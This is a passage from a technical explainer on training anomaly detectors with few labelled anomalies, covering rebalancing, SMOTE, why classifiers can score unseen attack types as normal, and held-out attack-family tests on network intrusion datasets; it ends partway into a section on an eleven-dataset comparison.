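The first column also shows how well undersampling would work, since an operator with 500 normal examples could discard 495 of them. Undersampling works better than ordinary training on all 500 but worse than margin adjustment, which uses the extra normal data to reduce noise.

Mor and Carmon prove that well-tuned logit adjustment does at least as well as margin adjustment when every class has the same signal strength, but margin adjustment can do better when rarer classes have stronger signals. A third method, class-dependent temperature, divides each class's score by its own constant during training. With two classes and no offset, this leaves the maximum-margin direction unchanged.

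For a two-class detector with an unrestricted offset, the choice matters less. Lyu and colleagues prove that margin adjustment then shifts the offset and leaves the weights exactly as they were, so it too only moves the threshold. They also work out when such a shift is useful. Let d be the number of features and S the squared distance of each class's mean from the midpoint between them, with noise of variance 1 in every feature. As d grows, there are three outcomes:

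- If d/n_A is much smaller than S, the classifier detects nearly all anomalies without any adjustment.
- If d/n_A lies well between S and S², the unadjusted classifier misses nearly all anomalies, while a suitable adjustment detects nearly all of them with few false positives.
- If d/n_A is much larger than S², no adjustment does better than chance.

Here too, what counts is the absolute number of anomalies, n_A, and not their share of the data.

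### Tests on images

Mor and Carmon tested their predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on two other image sets, MNIST and FashionMNIST. They used CLIP, a pretrained network, to turn each image into 512 numbers, then trained a kernel classifier, which compares inputs by distance, on those numbers. The rarest class had five training images and the most common had 500. They measured the error on the class where the classifier did worst.

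Much of the theory held up in experiments. Ordinary cross-entropy had high errors, particularly with a learned offset, and the predicted settings for logit adjustment and margin adjustment were close to the best on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the predicted settings fitted less well for logit adjustment and for margin adjustment without an offset. Mor and Carmon attribute this to classes that differ in signal strength or have overlapping signals, since their theoretical model excludes both.

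They also retrained the whole CLIP network on CIFAR-10 subsets, one of which had 1,000 aeroplanes, 500 cats and five horses, and here the theory was less reliable. The theory's setting for logit adjustment was slightly better than the standard one with ten classes but worse with three or four. Class-dependent temperature did about as well as margin adjustment but was more sensitive to tuning. The theory assumes unlimited training and fixed features, while a network trained for a limited time also changes its features. All these tests used the same rare class in training and testing, so they measure how well a classifier recognises new examples of that class, not whether it can detect a class absent from training.

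### Is half and half the best training mix?

A common recipe is to rebalance the training data until half of it is anomalies. *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection* (Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues, 2025) tests this recipe in a model that can be solved exactly. All the data come from a single Gaussian distribution, and the anomalies are the points that lie beyond a hidden flat boundary on one side of it. A linear classifier has to recover the boundary's direction and its distance from the centre.

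This lets them separate three quantities that people often call simply "the imbalance":

- Intrinsic imbalance is how rare anomalies are in the world. It follows from the boundary's position: at two standard deviations from the centre, it cuts off about 2% of the cloud.
- Training imbalance is the share of anomalies in the training set, which the operator can choose.
- Test imbalance is the share in the test set, which affects some measures of performance but not others.

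Accuracy, for example, depends on the proportion of anomalies in the test set. When that proportion is the natural one, a classifier can score high accuracy by calling nearly everything normal. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of normal examples that raise no alarm, does not depend on that proportion. In the model, it was also the best guide to whether the classifier had found the right direction.

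Training on data with the natural share of anomalies was never optimal. When anomalies are very rare, a classifier can make few training errors by calling nearly everything normal, whatever the orientation of its boundary. Far more boundaries fit the data this way than by separating the classes correctly, so training that involves some randomness tends to end at one that calls nearly everything normal. Raising the share of anomalies increases the training error of such boundaries.

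But 50% was generally not optimal either. With 1.1 training examples per feature, balanced accuracy peaked at slightly more than 50% anomalies. With eight per feature, it peaked near 55%, while the match between the learned and true directions peaked near 45%. Pezzicoli and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. Anomalies cluster just beyond the boundary, so each one provides more information about the boundary's position than a typical normal example does, which favours training on more anomalies. But with too few normal examples, the space between the boundary and the bulk of the cloud is empty, and many wrong boundaries can pass through it.

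The amount of data also changed which imbalance mattered more. With 1.1 examples per feature, the result depended strongly on the training share and only mildly on the intrinsic share. With eight examples per feature, the intrinsic share had the strong effect and the training share the mild one. A poor choice of training share harmed the result more when training was more random, for instance because of a higher learning rate.

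Their evidence from real images is thinner. With CIFAR-10 aeroplanes as the anomalies, the results resembled the theory, but the effect was too small to be conclusive. On BTAD, a set of photographs of industrial products, they trained a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network and found that it did best when anomalies made up 10% to 30% of the training data. Reweighting the loss to compensate for the unequal classes lowered test accuracy at nearly every share. BTAD provided only 50 anomalies for training, so the exact range may not hold for other data, but the result is still a good reason to tune the share of anomalies.

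The model also describes easier conditions than an operator faces. In its equations, raising the share of anomalies in the training set means adding new, distinct anomalies while keeping the total number of examples fixed. An operator with five confirmed attacks can raise that share only by discarding normal flows or reusing the same five attacks. The model's hidden rule is the same in training and testing, so a new kind of anomaly never appears.

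### Oversampling and SMOTE

Oversampling reuses the known attacks, in the simplest version by copying each one. Training on 99 copies of an attack gives the same total loss as giving it a weight of 99, so the argument about fading weights also applies.

SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which dates from 2002, creates new points instead of copies. It picks an anomaly x_i, finds its nearest neighbours among the other anomalies (five by default), picks one of them, x_j, and places a synthetic anomaly at a random position on the line between the two:

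x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

If one recorded attack lasts 2 seconds with 10 packets, another lasts 6 seconds with 30 packets, and λ is 0.25, the synthetic attack lasts 3 seconds and has 15 packets. Every synthetic attack lies between two recorded ones in this way. If all the recorded attacks last between 1 and 8 seconds, SMOTE will never produce a botnet connection that stays open for an hour, however many synthetic attacks it generates.

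Interpolation also preserves coincidences. Suppose five recorded attacks all happen to use even-numbered source ports, and a yes/no feature records whether the port is even. Every synthetic attack interpolated from them will have the same value for that feature, so generating 1,000 makes the pattern look far better established without adding any evidence for it.

With so few anomalies, SMOTE may interpolate between different kinds of attack. Five recorded anomalies have at most four neighbours each, so SMOTE can pair any two of them. The midpoint between a one-packet port scan and a minute-long flood of 5,000 packets is a 30-second connection with about 2,500 packets. SMOTE would label that connection an attack, though it could easily be an ordinary download.

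As Mor and Carmon note, SMOTE does not change the maximum-margin linear classifier when the training data are linearly separable. Each synthetic point lies between two real anomalies, and a linear boundary that leaves a certain margin to both leaves at least that margin to the synthetic point, so the point adds no new constraint.

Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) prove in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that SMOTE with default settings tends to copy the original anomalies as their number grows. They also prove that it places very few points near the edge of the region that anomalies occupy, where extra examples could be most useful. On most of the 13 tabular datasets they tested, not rebalancing was competitive with ten rebalancing methods, including deep generative models. One of their own SMOTE variants looked promising when they made the imbalance more severe.

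SMOTE's popularity rests partly on favourable comparisons. Intharah and colleagues examined 76 papers and found that new methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the decided comparisons in their inventors' own papers. Independent studies found that the gains shrank with strong classifiers and tuned thresholds. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. A synthetic training example can then lie between a training anomaly and a test anomaly, which gives the classifier information about the test set and can inflate its results. Intharah and colleagues accept that oversampling helps in some settings, but recommend comparing any new version with class weights and a tuned threshold.

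Theory can justify SMOTE for known kinds of anomaly. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, bound the difference between a classifier's error on SMOTE's synthetic examples and its error on the true minority distribution. That distribution is the one the recorded anomalies came from, so if a network operator has recorded only port scans, the guarantee covers future port scans but not botnets. A different technique scatters synthetic anomalies over the whole input space, so they need not resemble any recorded attack.

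## Why a classifier can call a new kind of attack normal

Suppose a network operator has unlimited labelled flows, half of them benign and half of them attacks of known kinds. Scarce labels and class imbalance are then not a problem, and a classifier can learn to separate the two halves as well as possible. It can still give a new kind of attack a lower anomaly score than almost any benign flow.

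### The ideal classifier compares two densities

Write p_N(x) for the density of normal data at x, p_K(x) for the density of known attacks, and s for the share of normal examples in the training data. By Bayes' theorem, an example at x is normal with probability

P(normal | x) = s·p_N(x) / ( s·p_N(x) + (1 − s)·p_K(x) ).

The classifier with the fewest errors calls x normal wherever this exceeds one half, which is wherever

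p_N(x) / p_K(x) > (1 − s) / s.

The left side is a likelihood ratio, and class imbalance affects only the threshold on the right. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more of the known attacks at a given false-positive rate.

This formula does not include other kinds of attack. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* calls the result "false negative modeling". The ratio is large where normal data are common, but it can also be large where normal data are rare, if known attacks are even rarer there. In the paper's example, a classifier learns from healthy patients and from sick patients with high blood pressure, and then a patient arrives with very low blood pressure. Such a reading is rare among healthy patients but even rarer among the sick patients in the training data, so the classifier labels the new patient healthy.

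A normal-only detector that puts a threshold on p_N(x) would flag this patient. This is the same test with p_K(x) replaced by a constant, as if anomalies were equally likely everywhere.

### A case with one measurement

Let a single measurement x follow N(0,1) in normal traffic and N(4,1) in known attacks. The logarithm of the ratio is

log p_N(x) − log p_K(x) = −x²/2 + (x − 4)²/2 = 8 − 4x.

The squared terms cancel, so the log ratio is linear in x. With balanced data, the classifier raises an alarm when x > 2. It misses 2.3% of known attacks and flags 2.3% of benign flows. The table compares its log ratio with −log p_N(x), the score of an ideal detector that models only normal data.

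| x | Share of normal data at least this far from 0 | Log ratio in favour of normal | Normal-only anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 in a billion | 32 | 18.9 |
| −3 | 0.27% | 20 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.006% | −8 | 8.9 |

At the centre of the normal data, the odds in favour of normal are e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. At x = −6 they are e³², or about 80 trillion to 1, although only one normal flow in a billion lies that far to the left. The classifier is therefore most confident where normal data almost never occur. A flow at −6 is six standard deviations from the normal mean and ten from the attack mean, so "normal" would be the right answer if those two classes were the only possibilities.

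Now let a new kind of attack follow N(−6,1). With thresholds set for 1% false positives, the two detectors perform as follows:

| Detector | Raises an alarm when | Known attacks detected | New attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal classifier | x > 2.33 | 95% | practically 0% |
| Ideal normal-only detector | x is more than 2.58 from 0 | 92% | 99.97% |

The classifier's AUROC is 0.998 for known attacks and about 0.00001 for new ones, far below chance. To catch half the new attacks, an operator would have to lower the threshold to −6, which would raise an alarm on almost every benign flow. Rebalancing would not help, because here it only moves the threshold, and training on more examples of the known attacks would only produce the same line, 8 − 4x.

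This outcome depends on the shapes of the curves. If the known attacks had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the squared terms would no longer cancel. The log ratio at −6 would be −4.8, and the ideal classifier would raise an alarm below −4.3 as well as above 1.7. Varied known attacks can therefore give some protection against unrecorded ones. But the left-hand boundary would be hard to learn from data, because only about one known attack in 60,000 would lie beyond it. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* proposes adding synthetic anomalies across the whole input space, which supplies examples beyond the boundary.

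### Do known attacks represent future ones?

The general argument has three premises, each with exceptions: known attacks do not represent future ones, a classifier learns only what separates those known attacks from normal data, and it extrapolates on any other data.

Sommer and Paxson (2010) described this problem early on for network security in *Outside the Closed World*. The closed-world assumption is that anything that doesn't match the examples of one class belongs to the other. A classifier trained on known attacks would therefore treat everything unlike them as benign. They argued that this assumption doesn't hold in real networks, and that machine learning is better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding new ones.

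In *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014) made a similar criticism of detectors that start from a classifier and then add unlabelled data. They argued that an anomaly detector should be built on a method that characterises the data rather than one that discriminates between classes. To illustrate this, they simulated two clusters of normal data and one cluster of anomalies in two dimensions, then added two new anomaly clusters to the test data. They measured the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0% and 1%.

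When training and testing used the same clusters, the classifiers clearly beat SVDD, a method that models only normal data by enclosing it in a sphere. With the new clusters, a support vector machine and a classifier that also used unlabelled data both did worse than SVDD, however many labels they had, even though SVDD scored only about 40%.

Whether a classifier catches a new cluster of attacks depends on where the cluster lies. In the one-measurement example, a new attack that follows N(6,1) lies beyond the known attacks, and the classifier catches 99.99% of it, a higher share than it catches of the known kind. The simulation therefore shows that classifiers can fail on new kinds of anomaly, but not how often they do. Görnitz and colleagues also tested detectors on real web traffic, with different classes of attack in training and testing, but they compared only SVDD and its extensions,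 so their evidence against classifiers comes from the simulation.

Real attacks that are new to a classifier often share features with known ones. In *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Seck and colleagues (2023) trained a support vector machine on normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks from NSL-KDD, a public intrusion dataset. They expected it to generalise to probes, which resemble denial-of-service attacks, but not to privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains rights that an ordinary user lacks. The area under its precision–recall curve was 0.787 on probes (chance is 0.200) and 0.037 on privilege escalation (chance is 0.007). A one-class support vector machine, trained only on normal data, scored 0.827 on probes and 0.405 on privilege escalation.

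The classifier beat chance on both, so training on one attack was of some use in detecting the others. But on privilege escalation it did far worse than a detector trained without any attacks. Whether known attacks represent a new one depends on the new attack, which the operator does not know during training.

### What a classifier has reason to learn

Add a second measurement to the earlier example, the duration y of a connection. Suppose duration has the same distribution q(y) in benign traffic and in known attacks, and is independent of x. The likelihood ratio becomes

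p_N(x)·q(y) / ( p_K(x)·q(y) ) = p_N(x) / p_K(x).

Duration cancels out, so even with unlimited data, the best classifier for known attacks ignores it. If an attack is unusual only in keeping a connection open for nine hours, the classifier will flag it at the same rate as benign traffic, and the AUROC for that attack will be 0.5. The classifier can still use x to catch an attack that is unusual in both measurements.

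A neural network can lose such information earlier, when it turns the input into a representation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, studied this in a related problem, where an operator tries to use a classifier trained on several ordinary classes to recognise inputs that belong to none of them. They trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then scored pictures of dogs by how far their representations lay from those of the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the two animals' representations overlapped heavily.

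Training on more classes reduces the problem but does not remove it. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 image classes, and gave a linear classifier their representations of familiar and new images, with labels saying which were which. No real detector would have those labels, yet the classifier still could not fully separate the two groups on the harder image sets.

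Even when the representation contains the necessary information, a detector has to use the right dimensions of it. When Li and colleagues restricted the distance calculation to the most useful dimensions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the new images to choose those dimensions, and dimensions that helped with one set of new images made detection worse on others.

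Flagging inputs the classifier is uncertain about would be the wrong policy in the one-measurement example, because the classifier is least certain at x = 2, between normal traffic and known attacks, and almost completely certain at −6. Li and colleagues make the same objection to a family of methods. Uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to is different from uncertainty about whether it belongs to any of them. The first kind arises for ambiguous but ordinary inputs and may be absent for new ones.

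The premise that a classifier learns only what separates its training classes is too strong if taken literally. The network may learn other features even though training gives it no reason to, and features useful for one distinction may also serve another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks, but they object that nothing in the training makes such results dependable.

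### How the classifier's shape decides the rest

With a million normal flows and a million known attacks, the expected number of training examples below −6 is about 0.001. A trained classifier's output there depends on how its formula continues beyond the data:

- Logistic regression extends the straight line, so it becomes more confident the further a flow lies to the left.
- A decision tree gives every flow to the left of its last split the same score, however extreme the flow is.
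- A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel compares each flow with the training examples. Far from all of them the similarities fade to zero, and the verdict depends on the sign of a constant offset.

Lau and colleagues propose measuring part of this difference with the closing number of a type of classifier, which is the smallest number of such classifiers whose regions can overlap to form a closed region with positive volume. If the region a detector treats as normal is not closed, it extends to infinity in some direction, and an anomaly can be arbitrarily extreme in that direction without raising an alarm.

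The closing number, the minimum number of units needed to enclose a region, is n + 1 in n dimensions when each unit makes a flat cut that divides space in two. The one-dimensional classifier in the example therefore needs two cuts, but it has only one, at x = 2. The second would have to be on the left, and the training data give no reason to put one there because the known attacks all lie on the right. A flow with 82 features needs at least 83 cuts, facing in suitable directions. A single radial unit, which responds only near a central point, can enclose a region by itself.

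Lau and colleagues favour the equality separator, which falls between these extremes. It treats points near a learned flat surface as normal and points far from it on either side as anomalous. Its closing number is n, and almost any arrangement of n such surfaces produces a closed region.

One test of these designs used 100 points in two dimensions. Normal points lay on a circle of radius 1, training anomalies on a circle of radius 2, and the new anomalies in the test on a circle of radius 0.5. Random guessing would score 0.75 on the precision–recall measure. A network with flat cuts throughout averaged 0.62, and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel scored 0.54. Both had learned that anomalies lie outside the normal circle, so the new ones inside it looked especially normal. Replacing only the network's output with an equality separator raised its average to 0.83, and also using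 radial units in the hidden layers raised it to 1.00.

The Gaussian kernel's low score suggests that relying on local similarity alone is risky, since a classifier can combine similarities in a way that still leaves the wrong region open. Results from NSL-KDD also show that closed regions have a drawback. A network of radial units scored 0.356 on denial-of-service attacks, the kind it was trained on, while chance would give 0.435. Lau and colleagues found that such units worked well in two dimensions but were hard to train in many. Equality separators learned the known attacks well and scored 0.510 on remote-access attacks, compared with 0.180 for flat cuts and 0.220 for chance, but they scored only 0.045 on privilege escalation. The choice of shape can considerably change how a classifier extrapolates, but it can't add information about attacks missing from the training data.

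### Measuring the bias from labelled anomalies

If labelled anomalies can pull a detector away from unfamiliar ones, the effect should be measurable by training the detector with and without them. Ye and colleagues define a detector's scoring bias as the gap between its detection rate and the best rate that its type of model could achieve at the same false-positive rate. Nobody can usually compute that best rate, so they also define a relative scoring bias between two detectors with scores s and s′:

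ξ(s, s′) = detection rate of s′ − detection rate of s,

where each detector has its own threshold, set for the same false-positive rate. If s comes from normal data alone and s′ from normal data plus labelled anomalies, a positive ξ means that the labels helped. In the one-measurement example, ξ is about +3 percentage points for known attacks and −100 for new ones. The bias belongs to a pair of detectors and a particular kind of anomaly, so one average over all anomalies can hide it.

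Ye and colleagues measured it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with tops as normal data. They trained Deep SVDD on 6,000 tops, then trained Deep SAD, its semi-supervised counterpart, on the same tops plus 600 labelled pictures of either shirts or sneakers. All thresholds aimed at 5% false positives. These are the average detection rates:

| Test anomaly | Tops only | Tops and labelled shirts | Tops and labelled sneakers |
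|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% |

Training with labelled shirts greatly improved the detection of pullovers and coats, which look like shirts. But it cut the detection of boots from 92% to 29%, and trousers became only slightly more likely than normal tops to raise an alarm. Training with labelled sneakers improved the detection of footwear and bags and barely reduced the detection of other items.

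The difference appears to depend on how close the labelled anomalies are to normal data. Shirts resemble tops, and Ye and colleagues suggest that separating them requires large changes in the anomaly score, which affect other classes unevenly. Sneakers are already far from tops, so a small change is enough. They found the same pattern in mobile-phone radio signals. Adding 2,000 labelled examples of one narrowband attack to 20,000 normal recordings raised detection of a similar narrowband attack from 2% to 93%, but lowered detection of a wideband attack from 99% to 38%. When the labelled examples came from a wideband attack, which looks very different from normal signals, detection rates for the other attacks hardly changed.

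With 2,000 labelled attacks, scarcity is unlikely to explain the losses. A greater variety of labels helped more. After training on both shirts and sneakers, Deep SAD improved on most kinds of clothing, but it still got worse on trousers in all three mixtures that Ye and colleagues tried.

These results also complicate the advice of Görnitz and colleagues to start from a description of normal data. Deep SAD starts from the same description as Deep SVDD and only adds a push that drives labelled anomalies away from the centre, yet labelled shirts made it miss boots that Deep SVDD had caught. The size of the drop in detection varied with the design. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct tops well and labelled shirts badly still detected 90% of boots, down from 98% without the shirts, but its detection of sneakers fell from 74% to 47%.

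Ye and colleagues prove that an estimate of the bias ξ converges to the true value as the validation data grow. Under their bound, halving the permitted error requires four times as many examples, and the number needed rises steeply as anomalies make up less of the validation data. The guarantee assumes that the validation anomalies come from the same distribution as those the detector will face. An operator therefore cannot estimate the bias for a new kind of attack, only for kinds already on record.

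## What tests on held-out attack families show

A classifier can give a new kind of attack a lower anomaly score than ordinary traffic, but simulated examples cannot show how often that happens with real attacks. A held-out family test estimates this from recorded traffic. Researchers remove every flow of one attack family from the training data, train the detector on the rest, and set its alarm threshold using separate benign flows. They then measure what fraction of the held-out family's flows raise an alarm, return that family to the training data, and repeat with the next one.

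The network, the benign traffic and the software that measures flows stay the same, so a drop in detection comes from the family's absence from training. The researchers still have to decide what counts as a family. Holding out one kind of password guessing is a weak test of detecting new attacks if a similar kind stays in the training data.

### Four classifiers and six families

Zaro tested four classifiers. The best, a random forest, caught 76% of unseen attacks on average. The others were XGBoost, a convolutional network (1D-CNN) that slides small filters along the list of features, and the FT-Transformer, which handles each feature much as a language model handles a word. Zaro trained every classifier on 80,000 benign flows and up to 15,000 flows from each attack family, and repeated everything with five random seeds, which changed the sampled flows and the models' starting state.

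With all six families in training, every classifier detected at least 99.9% of new attack flows at a threshold set for 1% false positives. These are the average detection rates at the same false-positive setting when Zaro held each family out:

| Held-out family | Test flows | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service from one source (DoS) | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
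| Denial of service from many sources (DDoS) | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean of the six | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

All four classifiers caught DDoS when it was held out, probably because its traffic volumes resemble those of the DoS attacks still in training. But the neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS flows when DoS was held out and DDoS was in training.

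The means give 32 web-attack flows as much weight as 5,000 DoS flows. If every flow counts equally, the means rise to 85% for the random forest, 70% for XGBoost and 37% for each neural network. XGBoost's result depends heavily on whether an operator cares more about catching many attack flows or many attack types.

Averaging over seeds also hides large differences. The random forest detected 81% to 85% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. The FT-Transformer detected 88% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. An operator who trains one detector gets one of these outcomes and could not tell which from tests on known attacks, because the classifiers score close to 100% on those with every seed. One would expect this variation if the training data leave a classifier's output on unfamiliar traffic largely undetermined, so that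 small changes in the sample can flip it.

Resistance to small alterations of known attacks was no better a predictor of how well a detector caught unseen attacks. Under the strongest realistic alterations that Zaro tried, the FT-Transformer still caught 94.6% of known attacks, compared with 22.8% of held-out ones. XGBoost and the random forest were equally resistant, yet the forest caught almost twice as many of the unseen attacks as XGBoost did.

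Zaro also trained the two tree-based classifiers to tell the attack families apart and raised an alarm whenever their confidence in "benign" was low. This lowered the random forest's average detection rate on held-out families to 67.0% and raised XGBoost's to 52.7%. Most of XGBoost's gain came from botnets, where its detection rate rose from 21% to 90%. Both classifiers still missed more than 70% of port scans and web attacks.

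The tree-based classifiers did better on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Over three seeds, the average detection rate on held-out families was 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN. Both tree-based classifiers caught nearly all password guessing when it was held out of training, although XGBoost had caught only 4% of it in the first dataset. Port scans and web attacks remained difficult to detect. The random forest caught 45% of port scans and 56% of web attacks, and XGBoost caught 18% and 15%.

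These results are only partly independent of the first. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that the same institute produced both datasets, running a similar scenario a year later on a cloud network with hundreds of machines. The large change for password guessing suggests that a detection rate for an unseen family is specific to one network and one way of carrying out the attack, so applying it to the whole family would be risky.

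### Detectors trained only on benign traffic did worse

If classifiers miss new attacks because they learn from old ones, a detector trained without any attacks might do better. Zaro tested two such detectors, with thresholds set in the same way. One was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and gives high scores to flows that take few splits to isolate. The other was an autoencoder, which gives high scores to flows it reconstructs badly.

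| Attack family | Isolation forest: detected | Isolation forest: AUROC | Autoencoder: detected | Autoencoder: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 0.3% | 0.884 | 4.7% | 0.855 |
| DDoS | 0.0% | 0.883 | 0.6% | 0.959 |
| Port scan | 61.0% | 0.973 | 17.9% | 0.974 |
| Password guessing | 0.0% | 0.867 | 0.0% | 0.886 |
| Botnet | 1.7% | 0.747 | 4.5% | 0.780 |
| Web attack | 0.0% | 0.915 | 0.0% | 0.951 |
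| Mean | 10.5% | 0.878 | 4.6% | 0.901 |

Both detectors scored well below the weakest classifier's 22.8%. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 1% of flows would catch 1% of attacks, and the isolation forest did worse than that on four of the six families. It missed almost every DDoS flow, while all the classifiers caught them.

Zaro attributes this to the long tail of benign traffic, which contains many odd but harmless flows. At a 1% false-positive rate, a normal-only detector raises an alarm only when a flow looks stranger than 99% of benign flows. A single password guess may look much like an employee's typing mistake, and one connection in a flood may look like an ordinary website visit. The attack may be obvious from thousands of such flows together, but these detectors score each flow separately.

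A classifier has an advantage here because it learns from known attacks which kinds of unusual behaviour matter. A very long backup may be rare in normal traffic, but a classifier can still give it a low score if no known attack looks like it, so the threshold doesn't have to be so high that it misses attacks. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the classifier divides by the density of known attacks, which is harmful when a new attack is unlike the old ones but useful when it shares some of their features. In Zaro's data, the benefit outweighed the harm for most attack families.

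Port scans were the exception: the isolation forest caught 61% of them, more than the random forest's average of 48% and far more than any of the other classifiers. This supports the idea that normal-only detectors can find attacks that classifiers miss, but only for one family out of six. Zaro included the two detectors as reference points and did not test more elaborate normal-only methods, so the detectors' low scores don't rule out better results from such methods.

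### How AUROC can be 0.9 when detection is near zero

The autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.959 on DDoS attacks but detected only 0.6% of them. On average, a DDoS flow had a higher anomaly score than 95.9% of benign flows, but it had to score higher than 99% of them to trigger an alarm.

Suppose every attack flow scores higher than exactly 96% of benign flows, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. The detector then catches no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and all of them at 5%. On the network with 1,000,000 flows a day and 100 attack flows, a 5% rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day, too many for the operator to run the detector at that rate.

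False-positive rates from 0% to 1% take up a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so performance in that range can contribute at most 0.01 to the area under the curve (AUROC). In principle, a detector that catches no anomalies at false-positive rates below 1% can still have an AUROC of 0.99.

AUROC can also rank detectors wrongly. On held-out families, XGBoost had a slightly higher mean AUROC than the random forest (0.966 versus 0.963), but at the 1% threshold it caught 40.2% of unseen attacks, while the random forest caught 76.2%. For port scans alone, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but detected only about 10% of them.

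A high AUROC means the score contains information about attacks. That could be useful to an operator who has an easy second check for suspicious flows and can therefore use a lower threshold. But a high AUROC is poor evidence that a monitor will work well when its alarms go straight to an analyst.

### The opposite result on two rare attacks

*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares supervised and normal-only detectors as baselines for its own training loss, which uses known attacks to help model benign traffic. Its dataset, Lycos2017, comes from the same five days of traffic as Zaro's main dataset. *Network Intrusion Detection*, which introduced Lycos2017, reports errors in the flows already published from that traffic and describes a new tool that recalculated them from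 the raw recordings.

Wilkie and colleagues trained on half of the data, which included 11 kinds of attack, and kept two others, Heartbleed and SQL injection, for testing only. Heartbleed exploits a bug in encryption software to read a server's memory. SQL injection inserts database commands into a website's input. The table gives the AUROC for each and the false-positive rate at 95% detection of the attack flows. All figures are averages over 20 training runs.

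| Detector | Heartbleed: AUROC | Heartbleed: false positives at 95% detection | SQL injection: AUROC | SQL injection: false positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.072 | 99.4% | 0.996 | 0.6% |
| Siamese network (supervised) | 0.692 | 32.6% | 0.997 | 0.7% |
| Autoencoder (normal-only) | 0.995 | 2.3% | 0.686 | 34.7% |
| One-class SVM (normal-only) | 0.993 | 6.8% | 0.745 | 28.7% |
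| Deep SVDD (normal-only) | 0.986 | 9.5% | 0.718 | 60.1% |
| Isolation forest (normal-only) | 0.955 | 11.0% | 0.722 | 65.8% |

A Siamese network learns to place flows of the same class close together and flows of different classes far apart. The ordinary supervised network's AUROC of 0.072 on Heartbleed means that, on average, it scored a Heartbleed flow as less suspicious than about 93% of benign flows. The likelihood ratio predicts this failure, and here it occurs in recorded traffic. The flows were very unlike benign traffic, as the autoencoder's AUROC of 0.995 shows, but the supervised network scored them as even less like the attacks it was trained on.

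For SQL injection, the order reversed, and the supervised networks did better than the normal-only detectors. SQL injection flows probably look much like other web requests, which would explain why the normal-only detectors struggled. The supervised networks' advantage seems to come from training on two similar web attacks, password guessing and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page). When Zaro held out all web attacks together, the two neural networks caught 6% and 16% of them.

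Averaged over the two attacks, the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.841 and the supervised network's was 0.534. The autoencoder's lead comes entirely from Heartbleed, which has very few examples. The smallest attack class in Lycos2017 has 11 flows, and other corrected versions of the same traffic contain 11 Heartbleed flows and 12 SQL injection flows. Zaro excluded Heartbleed as too small to evaluate. Averaging over 20 training runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but every run is tested on the same few attack flows. If those flows come from one attack session, they provide little more evidence than a single flow would.

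The studies agree much better about normal-only detectors than their averages suggest. An autoencoder trained on benign traffic is not trained on any of the 13 kinds of attack, so its results on the 11 "known" kinds are also tests on unseen attacks. On those, Wilkie and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.857 for the autoencoder and 0.768 for the isolation forest, both lower than in Zaro's test. To detect 95% of an average attack class, the autoencoder needed a false-positive rate of 21% and the isolation forest needed 59%. A normal-only detector can work at a strict threshold if the attack is extreme enough, but most attacks in this traffic were not as extreme as Heartbleed, for which one variant of the autoencoder caught 95% of flows with under 0.1% false positives.

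The studies differ mainly in their supervised results, and most of that difference comes from which attacks the researchers held out and which related attacks they left in the training data. The choice of model also matters, since Wilkie and colleagues' supervised baselines were neural networks, while Zaro's best classifier was a random forest.

### Evidence from eleven datasets

Detectors that don't use labels also did better in a larger comparison. In *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) tested 47 detectors on 11 public intrusion datasets. They left the test half of each dataset unchanged and removed one attack category at a time from the training half, which gave 58 reduced training sets.

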